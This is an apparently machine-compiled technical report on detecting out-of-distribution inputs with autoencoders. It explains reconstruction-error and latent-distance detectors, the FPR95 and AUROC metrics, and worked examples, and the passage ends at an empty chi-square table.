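# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with autoencoder latent spaces, and how distance thresholds define the outlier region

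## How an autoencoder places training data in a latent space

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to a picture of an eleventh, often with high confidence. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, attribute this problem to the classifier's decision boundaries, which divide the entire input space among the known classes, so each class's region extends far beyond the training examples.

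Some methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input to a short vector and then rebuilds the input from that vector. The vectors for the training data occupy a region of the latent space, the space of all such vectors, and a detector can treat any input whose vector falls outside that region as unfamiliar. Whether this works depends on how the autoencoder places the training data in the latent space.

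### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction loss

The encoder $e$ turns an input $x$ of $n$ numbers into a latent code $z = e(x)$ of $p$ numbers, where $p$ is usually much smaller than $n$. The decoder $d$ turns the code back into an approximation of the input, $\hat{x} = d(z)$. The latent space is the $p$-dimensional space in which the codes lie. Training adjusts both halves together to minimise the average reconstruction error over the $N$ training examples:

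$$\min_{e,\,d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - d(e(x_i))\rVert^2$$

In their survey *Autoencoders*, Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) write the same objective with a general measure of distance, which is usually squared error. Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and Vernekar and colleagues used a latent space of 8 dimensions for these images.

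If the code were as long as the input, the network could copy every pixel and reach zero loss without learning anything about digits. A code of eight numbers is too short for that, but the network can still reconstruct images well because much of a digit image is the same across examples. The corner pixels, for instance, are almost always black, so the decoder can learn to output black corners whatever the code. The slant of a stroke varies between examples, so the decoder can get it only from the code. Training therefore uses the eight coordinates to encode the ways in which the training examples differ most.

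When the encoder and decoder are both linear, Bank and colleagues note, the autoencoder recovers the same representation as principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions of greatest variance. Suppose the training points all lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at positions $(t, 0)$, and the code is a single number. The PCA solution keeps $t$ and drops the vertical coordinate. A new input at $(1, 5)$ then receives the code 1, the same code as the training point $(1, 0)$. The decoder returns $(1, 0)$, so the input can be detected by its reconstruction error of 5 but not by its latent position. An input at $(50, 0)$, well past the end of the training data, receives the code 50 and is reconstructed perfectly, so it can be detected only by its latent position.

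Nonlinear autoencoders can fit curved surfaces, while PCA is limited to flat ones, but they offer fewer guarantees. A narrow code is not necessarily meaningful. Bank and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can overfit even with a one-number code if the encoder and decoder have enough capacity to assign each training example an index. Nearby codes would then not necessarily correspond to similar inputs.

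### Variational autoencoders and the aggregate posterior

The plain reconstruction loss leaves open where in the latent space the codes should lie and how far apart. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds a constraint. Its encoder outputs two vectors for each input, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and these define a small Gaussian cloud $q(z \mid x)$ in place of a single point. During training the network draws a code from the cloud by computing $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a draw of standard Gaussian noise, and the decoder works from that noisy code. The loss then has two parts:

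$$\lVert x - d(z)\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the input's cloud with a standard Gaussian, called the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts. In one dimension, the KL penalty is zero for a cloud with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2.0, while shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 instead raises it to about 1.8. The penalty therefore discourages codes that are far from the origin or too precise. The reconstruction term has the opposite effect because the decoder cannot distinguish two inputs whose clouds coincide.

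For outlier detection the important object is the distribution of all the codes taken together. Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, call this the aggregated posterior, now usually the aggregate posterior:

$$q(z) = \int q(z \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of the data. To sample from it, one picks a training input at random and then draws a code from that input's cloud.

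In general, $q(z)$ is not a standard Gaussian, so distance from the origin does not directly measure unfamiliarity. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) attributes this to the penalty, which acts on each input's cloud separately and does not explicitly constrain their mixture. The mixture can therefore break up into separate clumps with holes between them. Makhzani and colleagues had already seen a mild case in which their two-dimensional VAE on MNIST roughly matched the outline of a Gaussian, but no test image landed in several patches inside that outline. Later papers call this the prior hole problem. *CoVAE* (2025) describes it as a failure of the aggregate posterior to match the prior, which leaves regions of the prior that do not decode to in-distribution data.

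A larger $\beta$ makes the holes smaller. According to *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025), a very high $\beta$ makes the aggregate posterior approximately match the prior. But it also causes posterior collapse, in which the clusters of different classes merge and the code no longer distinguishes them.

In theory, training determines the overall location and scale of the codes. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) derives this from the fact that shifting or stretching the latent space changes only the penalty. The reconstructions stay the same because the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder can compensate. At the optimum of the penalty, the aggregate posterior has mean zero and an average squared value of one along each axis. Many distributions meet this condition,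 including, in one dimension, a standard Gaussian and a pair of tight clusters near −1 and +1 with almost nothing between them. A real network whose training stops before the optimum may not meet it.

### The manifold hypothesis

Representing 784 pixels with eight numbers relies on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that high-dimensional real-world data lie on or near a surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. The manifold may curve, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of images of a three-dimensional object under different lighting and camera views. Each image has thousands of pixels, but a few numbers are enough to describe the positions of the lamp and camera.

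Estimates of intrinsic dimension support the general claim more strongly than they support any exact figure. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives a range of 8 to 11 for MNIST images of the digit 1, but the eight estimators it ran on those images returned values from 7.9 to 84.7. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a range of 25 to 40 for the photographs in ImageNet. The same paper notes that the hypothesis cannot hold when the measured variables are independent of one another. An image of pure static, for instance, has as many degrees of freedom as pixels.

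Data with several classes probably doesn't lie on a single surface. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that each class has roughly its own manifold, separate from the others and with its own dimension. For example, one can deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 while passing only through 2s, but deforming a 2 into an 8 produces intermediate shapes that are neither.

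Brown and colleagues compared one generative autoencoder trained on a whole dataset with a set of autoencoders trained on one class each, using the same total compute. They scored the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better. On MNIST the single model scored 19.1 and the per-class models 13.5, while a control that split the images at random scored 23.7. The pattern was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. But on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, the difference was well within the error bars, and on CIFAR-100 the per-class models did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attributed to too few images per class. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites this work as the evidence for separate manifolds in image data.

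If the hypothesis is right, training codes should gather in clumps, roughly one per class, with few codes in the gaps between them. But the decoder also produces an output for every point in the gaps. Brown and colleagues prove that a continuous decoder maps an unbroken region of latent space to an unbroken set of outputs. Somewhere between the clump for 2s and the clump for 8s, it must therefore generate images that belong to neither class.

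Kalinin analyses the gaps in a simplified VAE where each class consists of a single image. The classes occupy separate domains divided by narrow walls, where the best possible decoder outputs a blend of the two images. Two other results matter for any detector that relies on latent distance. First, the separation between classes grows only with the logarithm of how different their images are, so a large difference in pixels may appear as a small difference in position. Second, a rare class lies in the tail of the prior. In one calculation, a class with 5% of the data received 0.2% of the prior's probability. A legitimate but uncommon training example can therefore lie where a detector would look for outliers. These results describe an idealised model. When Kalinin trained a real VAE on the digits 0 and 1, raising the penalty drew the two classes together as predicted, but the measured wall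 narrowed, whereas the theory predicts that it widens. That measurement used only the means of the clouds and ignored their spread, so it neither confirms nor refutes the predicted widths.

### In-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Both terms depend on the training set. In one experiment, for example, Vernekar and colleagues used the digits 0 to 4 as ID and 5 to 9 as OOD.

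Researchers also call OOD data near-OOD if it looks like the training data or shares its subject matter, and far-OOD otherwise. A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday categories, as the ID data. In *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of treating CIFAR-100, which has the same format but different categories, as near-OOD. Their far-OOD data come from six other collections, including SVHN and a set of texture photographs. These labels reflect how similar the datasets look to people, so far-OOD inputs are not necessarily easier for a detector to identify.

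### Latent space and feature space

Several influential detection methods work in a classifier's feature space rather than an autoencoder's latent space. The feature space consists of the classifier's internal activations, usually those of the last hidden layer. Both spaces represent inputs as short vectors, and papers often apply the same distance formulas in each, but the models are trained differently. A classifier is trained to tell classes apart, so its activations can lose detail that does not help with that. An autoencoder has to preserve whatever contributes most to rebuilding the input, including backgrounds and lighting unrelated to the class.

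A feature space also lacks a decoder unless someone adds one. An autoencoder can decode any point in its latent space into an image for inspection, whereas a point in feature space is only a list of activations and may not correspond to any image.

Ascarate and colleagues say that class labels make anomaly detection much easier, so a good result in a classifier's feature space is weak evidence that the same method will work in the latent space of an autoencoder trained without labels. Vernekar and colleagues' more basic objection to feature-space detection is that the training distribution is defined over inputs, while a detector that uses only features depends on what the classifier happened to learn.

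### Measuring a detector: FPR95 and AUROC

A detector scores how unusual each input is, flags inputs that score above a threshold, and accepts the rest. The two most common metrics for evaluating detectors are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input.

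The name FPR95 can be confusing because FPR stands for false positive rate, and the positive class here is ID. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepts, which would usually be called a missed detection. The rate of false alarms, meaning ID inputs that the detector rejects, is fixed in advance at 5%.

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and ten OOD inputs. Ten of the ID inputs score 1, nine score 2 and one scores 5, while two of the OOD inputs score 1.5 and eight score 4. A threshold of 2 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the two OOD inputs at 1.5, so FPR95 is 2 out of 10, or 20%. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, and it equals the share of the 20 × 10 = 200 ID–OOD pairs in which the OOD input scores higher. Each OOD input at 1.5 scores higher than ten ID inputs, and each one at 4 scores higher than nineteen, which makes 20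 + 152 = 172 pairs, or 86%. If the two low-scoring OOD inputs dropped from 1.5 to 0.5, AUROC would fall to 76%, but FPR95 would stay at 20% because it measures performance at only one threshold.

A detector can perform worse on inputs that look nothing like the training data than on inputs that resemble it. In 2019, Vernekar and colleagues tested a simplified detector that used Mahalanobis distance (distance from a mean, in units of the data's spread in each direction) in a classifier's feature space, with MNIST as the ID data. On handwritten letters, which closely resemble digits, it had an FPR95 of 31.2% and an AUROC of 93.2%. On random Gaussian noise, which resembles nothing in the training set, its FPR95 was 99.9% and its AUROC was 50.9%, about chance. On Omniglot, which contains characters from 50 alphabets, its AUROC was 19.8%, meaning that it usually rated the Omniglot characters as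 more typical than the digits.

### A worked example: two clouds

A small artificial case makes it easier to compare methods. Suppose a training set has two classes of equal size and an autoencoder gives each input a code in two dimensions. The codes of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction. One cloud has its centre at $(-2, 0)$ and the other at $(2, 0)$, so the centres are 4 units apart. The density of training codes is

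$$q(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}\big(z;\,(-2,0),\,I\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}\big(z;\,(2,0),\,I\big)$$

About 95% of each class's codes lie within 2.45 units of its centre. Across all classes, the codes have a mean at the origin and a variance of 5 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical.

A point can be close to training codes and still decode to something unlike any training image. The origin, for example, lies 2 units from both centres, inside the 95% circle of each cloud, and the density of training codes there is about 27% of the density at a centre. But if each class consisted of a single image, as in Kalinin's model, the best decoder would turn the origin into an even blend of the two images. Neither class would have a probability above 90% within about 0.55 units of the vertical axis.

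An ideally trained VAE would not produce these exact coordinates, because their horizontal variance is 5 and unit scale requires 1. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by $\sqrt{5}$ corrects this. It moves the centres to about ±0.89 and reduces each cloud's horizontal standard deviation to 0.45, so the separation relative to the spread is unchanged. The original round numbers are easier to calculate with and suit a plain autoencoder without rescaling.

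Intuition from two dimensions can also mislead in higher-dimensional latent spaces. Ascarate and colleagues stress that when $n$ is large, draws from a standard Gaussian in $n$ dimensions almost never fall near the centre, although the density is highest there. Most lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{n}$ from the origin. With 100 latent dimensions, typical codes are about 10 units from the origin, and a code exactly at the origin would be extremely unusual.

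### Three ways to flag an outlier

Three approaches use this geometry to detect outliers. The first passes an input through the encoder and decoder and flags it if the reconstruction error is large. The second measures the distance from the input's latent code to the training codes and flags the input if that distance is large. The third samples synthetic outliers from parts of the latent space that contain no training codes, then trains a detector to distinguish them from real data.

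## Detecting outliers by how badly the autoencoder rebuilds them

The reconstruction error that an autoencoder is trained to minimize can also serve as an outlier score. The network is trained to reconstruct only in-distribution (ID) data, so a large error suggests that an input is unlike the training data. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, credit this criterion to Japkowicz and colleagues, who published it in 1995.

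### From training to score

If an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits receives a picture of a shoe, its output will probably still resemble a digit, and many of its pixels will differ from the shoe's. A detector can use this difference as follows:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on ID data alone, and stop when the error on a held-out ID set no longer falls.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of every held-out ID example.
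3. Set the alarm threshold $\tau$ from those errors, for instance at the value that 95% of them fall below.
4. Pass each new input $x$ through both halves of the network and flag it if $\lVert x - d(e(x))\rVert^2 > \tau$.

This procedure needs no class labels or examples of outliers. It makes no assumption about the shape of the region occupied by the latent codes, and the finished detector need not store the training set. The reconstruction error also depends on the whole input, including what the encoder discards. In the earlier linear example, only this error separated the input $(1, 5)$ from the training point $(1, 0)$.

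This method can miss outliers because the loss does not require a large error on any input. In the same example, the distant input $(50, 0)$ had an error of zero, and researchers have often found autoencoders that rebuild real outliers well. Most later work on the method tries to fix this.

### Compressing the latent space

Zhou (2022) gives two preconditions for using reconstruction error to measure unfamiliarity in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The input's latent code must lie in the region that in-distribution codes occupy, and the decoder must turn every code in that region back into an in-distribution input.

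Suppose both conditions hold for an outlier. The decoder then returns something that belongs to the training distribution. The outlier does not belong to it, so the two differ and the error is large. If the outlier's code falls outside the region, nothing in the training determines the output, and the decoder may happen to return the outlier intact. Zhou therefore multiplies two factors:

$$P(x \text{ is ID}) = F\big(\lVert x - d(e(x))\rVert\big)\cdot P\big(e(x)\in S_{\text{ID}}\big)$$

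Here $S_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of ID latent codes, and $F$ is a decreasing function that converts an error into a probability. Only the second factor could identify $(50, 0)$ as an outlier.

Calculating it requires knowing where $S_{\text{ID}}$ ends. Zhou forces the ID codes to fill a small region of known shape during training, so any code outside that region counts as an outlier. But if the region is too small, the decoder cannot rebuild even ID inputs, which breaks the other precondition. The aim is therefore to compress the latent space as much as possible while still reconstructing ID inputs.

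To compress the latent space further, Zhou moved the autoencoder into a classifier's feature space, where it rebuilds the feature vector $v$, which carries less detail than the image. The encoder uses a linear layer to compute one score per class, then a softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A classification loss pushes almost all of the probability onto the correct class, so ID codes gather near the corners of the probability space. The largest probability then indicates whether a code lies in $S_{\text{ID}}$.

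Rebuilding $v$ from these probabilities alone would be hard, so Zhou gave each encoder step its own decoder. One rebuilds $v$ from the class scores, and the other rebuilds the class scores from the probabilities. The final score is the product of three terms, one for the largest probability and one for each decoder's error. Gaussians fitted to 2,000 held-out ID images put the three terms on a common scale.

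Zhou also divided the error by the length of the activation vector, because classifiers tend to produce smaller activations on unfamiliar images, and smaller vectors tend to have smaller errors. Suppose an ID vector of length 10 has an error of 1 and an OOD vector of length 2 has an error of 0.5. By raw error, the OOD vector looks more normal, but dividing by length gives 10% for the ID vector and 25% for the OOD vector.

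Zhou tested these changes by adding them one at a time to an earlier autoencoder detector. The tests used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as the OOD data.

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector, rebuilding images | 42.0% | 89.2% |
| Rebuild classifier features instead | 99.5% | 36.7% |
| Divide the error by the vector's length | 5.9% | 98.6% |
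| Compress the codes with a classification loss | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Rebuild each encoder step separately | 0.2% | 91.3% |
| Widen the fitted Gaussians | 1.5% | 99.4% |

Rescaling the error accounts for most of the improvement here, and compression for much less. The later changes mattered more on resized TinyImageNet pictures, which were harder to detect. FPR95 on these fell from 20.3% after the rescaling to 17.7% after the compression and 6.6% in the final version. The better of two rival methods that trained on data treated as outliers had an FPR95 of 18.7% on the same pictures.

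The paper's abstract reports the FPR95 of 0.2%, but it is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 91.3% beside it in the table. If a threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and rejects 99.8% of OOD inputs, the detector must rank at least 0.95 × 0.998 = 94.8% of ID–OOD pairs correctly, so at least one of the two figures must be inexact. The last row has no such conflict and is a safer summary of the method.

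The results also depended on the classifier. The figures above are for Wide-ResNet. With Dense-BC as the classifier and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, FPR95 on resized scene photographs was 14.6%, compared with 0.8% and 2.4% for two rival methods. Zhou attributes this to Dense-BC's predictions on ID data, which were not as confident as the method needs. To raise confidence, Zhou trained both classifiers without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This lowered Dense-BC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%, although Wide-ResNet lost only one point.

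Zhou calls the method unsupervised because it needs no OOD data, but both the classifier and the encoder train on class labels. The method therefore loses one of the main advantages of reconstruction error, which is that it works without labels.

### Training with negative samples

Another way to close the gap is to train on negative samples, which are inputs that the network should treat as outliers. An early version is *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), by Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga. Because a VAE pulls the latent cloud of every training input towards its Gaussian prior, the clouds of unfamiliar inputs may well land there too. Csiszárik and colleagues added a second Gaussian, the negative prior $\bar p(z)$, and a loss term that pulls the clouds of negative samples $\bar x$ towards it:

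$$L = L_{\text{VAE}}(x) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\bar x)\,\Vert\,\bar p(z)\big)$$

For greyscale images, they used ten latent dimensions and shifted the negative prior by 8 in each, which puts its centre about 25 units from the origin. They scored each input by either the KL divergence between its encoded distribution and the ordinary prior, or the VAE's estimate of its likelihood, which combines that divergence with the reconstruction term.

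The source of the negative samples made a large difference. With clothing images as ID data and digits as OOD, an ordinary VAE had an AUROC of 61% on the KL score. Using letters as negative samples raised this to 100%, while using images of random noise lowered it to 56%. Clothing images with added noise gave 70%. Csiszárik and colleagues suspect noise is too easy to recognise for the encoder to learn much from it about realistic outliers.

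Real datasets could fail as negatives too. When letters were the ID data and digits the outliers, training on clothing images raised the AUROC only from 37% to 45%. So they also generated negatives with the VAE. They trained the decoder to produce images that the encoder would place near the ordinary prior, and trained the encoder to send those images to the negative prior. This raised the AUROC to 75% for letters against digits and improved the KL score for every pairing of the three greyscale datasets, though not always the likelihood score. But they chose the size of the shift by testing on clothing against digits, so the results for that pair are probably somewhat optimistic.

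This method changes where outliers land in latent space, and it can work even if the decoder rebuilds them. In one test, Csiszárik and colleagues also trained the decoder to rebuild the negative samples. The model could then rebuild OOD digits, but the AUROC on the KL score remained 100%. The average KL divergence was about 16 for clothing and 322 for digits.

### Penalising low error outside the training data

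The normalized autoencoder, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses negative samples to correct the reconstruction error itself. It treats the error $E_\theta(x)$ of a network with weights $\theta$ as an energy and converts it into a probability:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{\int e^{-E_\theta(x')}\,dx'}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so a low error in an empty part of the input space takes probability away from the training data. Suppose only three inputs are possible, A, B and C, and the training data contain only A and B. A network that rebuilds all three perfectly gives each a probability of 1/3. If the error on C rises to 5, the probabilities of A and B rise to about 0.498 each, although the network rebuilds them no better than before. Training to maximise the probability of A and B therefore raises the error on C.

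The integral covers every possible input and is usually impossible to compute, but training needs only its gradient. The loss then becomes a difference between two average errors:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[E_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[E_\theta(x')\big]$$

The first average is the ordinary autoencoder loss. The second is taken over negative samples drawn from $p_\theta$, which are mostly found where the network's error is currently low. If the network rebuilds some region of outliers well, negative samples should appear in that region, and training then raises the error there.

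The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, obtained the negative samples with Langevin sampling, a random walk that tends to move towards lower error:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \lambda\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_i) + \sigma\varepsilon_i$$

Each step moves a point toward lower error and adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_i$. The collaboration also used a temperature setting to strengthen the move toward lower error. For each training batch, it ran ten steps, starting from the previous batch's final points but replacing 5% of them with new random ones. The walk takes place in input space, not in the latent space.

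The collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at the CERN particle accelerator, found two problems with the original loss. First, the network can keep lowering the loss by raising the error on negative samples without limit, which eventually made training diverge. A modified loss that favours equal average errors on the training data and the negative samples prevented this. Second, after long training with the modified loss, outlier detection began to get worse even though the averages stayed equal, because the region of low error had spread beyond the training data. Comparing the averages cannot reveal this, since negative samples can have the same average error as the training data but lie elsewhere.

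The Wasserstein normalized autoencoder replaces the difference in errors with a distance between the two sets of points:

$$W = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Each $\gamma$ pairs training examples $x$ with negative samples $x'$, and $W$ is the smallest average distance of any pairing. If the training points are at 0 and 1 and the negative samples at 0 and 5, the best pairing matches 0 with 0 and 1 with 5, so $W$ is 2. The loss no longer directly includes the reconstruction error of the training data. Training reshapes the error surface so that the random walk ends among the training data, which requires the error to be low there and higher elsewhere.

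The collaboration tested the method on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, and described each jet with eight measurements. The ID data were jets from top-quark pairs. The outliers were semivisible jets, a hypothetical kind in which some of the particles are dark matter and escape detection. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC close to 50% on these outliers, and narrowing its latent code from six numbers to as few as two made no difference.

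The new version separated the two kinds of jet well across a grid of possible semivisible jets, and it matched or outperformed every normalized autoencoder that the CMS Collaboration had trained. Retraining from different random starting weights changed the AUROC by less than two percentage points. The Wasserstein distance reached its minimum where detection was best, so it can be used to choose when to stop training, and no outliers are needed to make that choice. The method worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, which suggests that the penalty can substitute for the usual narrow latent code.

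Calculating the distance took about 90% of the training time, and training could take up to ten times as long as for the original normalized autoencoder. Scoring a new input takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder. Scaling to larger inputs may be harder, because the error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from $n$ samples can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples when each input has eight measurements, and images have hundreds or thousands of pixels. The collaboration suggests a faster approximation based on one-dimensional projections but did not test it.

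Training used no outliers, but the collaboration tuned the random walk's settings to maximise AUROC on semivisible jets, which are outliers. It required the negative samples to match the training data, and rejected higher-scoring settings that failed this requirement. This limits the bias towards the test outliers but does not remove it.

### Weighting the residual

The residual is the vector of differences between an input and its reconstruction. The standard score is its squared length, which gives every direction equal weight. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) argue in *MaRS* that this scoring rule has limited the method in feature space more than the quality of the reconstruction has.

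Their detector takes features $z$ from a frozen model, meaning a pretrained image model whose weights stay fixed. A small autoencoder compresses the 384 features to 128 numbers and rebuilds them as $\hat z$. The residual is $r = z - \hat z$, and the score is its Mahalanobis distance:

$$S(x) = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the ID residuals. Suppose these residuals have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another. A typical ID input might have the residual $(2, 0.2)$ and an outlier $(1, 1)$. By squared length the ID input looks stranger, at 4.04 against 2. The Mahalanobis scores are 2 for the ID input and 25.25 for the outlier, because a deviation of 1 is very unusual in the second direction.

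Real residuals showed a similar pattern. On microscope images of tumour cells, fewer than a third of the directions accounted for over 90% of the variance in the ID residuals. For each direction, Di Salvo and colleagues divided the average squared residual of outliers by that of ID images. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in the remaining, low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

MaRS averaged an AUROC of 86.0% across five shifts in medical images, including new scanners, other tumour types, children's chest X-rays and unfamiliar skin lesions. An autoencoder scored by residual length averaged 81.6%. MaRS also had a lower average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, 42.7% compared with 50.7%. The improvement was uneven. On skin lesions, with only 1,535 training images, the AUROC rose from 50.9% to 59.2%, still not far above chance.

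The advantage over other methods was smaller. Mahalanobis++, which measures distance in the same feature space but requires class labels, averaged 85.3%. A linear projection scored by residual length averaged 85.0%, well above the nonlinear autoencoder with the same kind of score. Di Salvo and colleagues did not report a linear projection combined with Mahalanobis scoring, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. They found the advantage over Mahalanobis++ statistically significant, but the test used three runs on the same five shifts, and Mahalanobis++ gives identical results in every run.

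Still, MaRS supports the conclusion from Zhou's ablation that a residual can be useful even when the score computed from it performs poorly. Unlike Zhou's detector, MaRS needs no labels for the images it monitors, although its main experiments used a frozen model trained on labelled images.

### Reconstruction error in a control task

All of these tests except the one on particle jets used images. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared a plain autoencoder with seven other detectors on a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and eight numbers describe its state at each step. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine or delayed observations. For each kind, they recorded 20 runs of up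 to 500 steps, with the fault beginning at step 166.

They compared the scores after each fault with scores from the same steps of a normal run, so that an upward drift in the score over time would not count as detecting a fault. Their false positive rate is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of faulty ones, which differs from the FPR95 used elsewhere in this report. The table gives averages over the nine faults.

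| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 87.4% | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics over a window of recent steps | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density estimate | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Disagreement among several predictive models | 72.0% | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130.3 |
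| Mahalanobis distance | 64.9% | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Divergence between nearby trajectories | 53.9% | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 49.5% | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The autoencoder came fifth on AUROC and was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. It had a higher AUROC and fewer false alarms than Mahalanobis distance but raised the alarm later. The top two detectors use information about how the state changes over time. This matters for faults such as delayed observations, where each recorded state is ordinary on its own but arrives too late. Even the best detector had an AUROC of only 69.7% on that fault.

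The result is weak evidence against reconstruction error in general. Mittag and colleagues tested only one environment and present the ranking as a demonstration of their framework. They also used plain squared error, without negative samples or a weighted residual, and each state had only eight numbers, which leaves an autoencoder little to compress.

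## Detecting outliers by their distance from the training data in latent space

A detector can also score an input's latent code instead of its reconstruction, flagging inputs whose codes lie far from those of the training data. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* to catch outliers that an autoencoder reconstructs well. They trained an autoencoder only on images of the digit 0 and found other digits with lower reconstruction errors than at least 48% of the held-out zeros. Any error threshold low enough to flag these digits would also flag those zeros.

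Their explanation also applies to the earlier input $(50, 0)$. The outlier lies close to the surface that the decoder can produce, but on a part of it far from any training example. Suppose one latent coordinate records the slant of a digit, and the training digits lean by at most 20 degrees. If the decoder has learned how slant changes an image, it may rebuild a digit leaning at 60 degrees very well, but the slant coordinate will still be far outside its usual range.

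This is the best argument for scoring the code. Reconstruction error measures what the code failed to capture, while latent distance measures how extreme the captured part is. Scoring the code also avoids running the decoder. However, no latent score can detect an input that shares its code with a training point, such as the earlier $(1, 5)$.

Reconstruction error and latent distance often rise together. In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) trained an autoencoder on 3D point clouds for slaughterhouse automation and found that the reconstruction error of new samples clearly increased with their distance from the nearest training code. Latent distance is therefore most useful when a sample's code is far from the training codes but its reconstruction error is small.

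### Mahalanobis distance

In one dimension, the number of standard deviations between a point $z$ and the mean, $|z-\mu|/\sigma$, is a natural measure of how unusual the point is. With several independent coordinates, one can divide each coordinate's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation and add the squares of the results.

Euclidean distance from the mean ignores correlation between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that the training codes stretch along a diagonal. The codes $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but only $(2, 2)$ lies along that diagonal.

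The solution is to transform the latent space until the codes have the same spread in every direction. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the training codes and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Choose a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$ and define $w = A^{-1}(z-\mu)$. The covariance of $w$ is then $A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top} = I$, and its squared length is

$$D^2(z) = w^\top w = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

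The Mahalanobis distance $D$ is therefore ordinary distance after this transformation. It is 2.05 for $(2, 2)$ and 8.94 for $(2, -2)$. MaRS applies the same formula to reconstruction residuals.

If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution, the $p$ coordinates of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians. $D^2$ is the sum of their squares, so by definition it has a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, the probability that $D$ exceeds $r$ is $e^{-r^2/2}$. Setting this to 5% gives $r = \sqrt{-2\ln 0.05} = 2.45$, the radius used earlier for the two clouds. For more dimensions, the radius comes from chi-square tables.

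| Latent dimensions $p$ | $\sqrt{p}$ | Radius holding 5% of codes | Radius holding 95% of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
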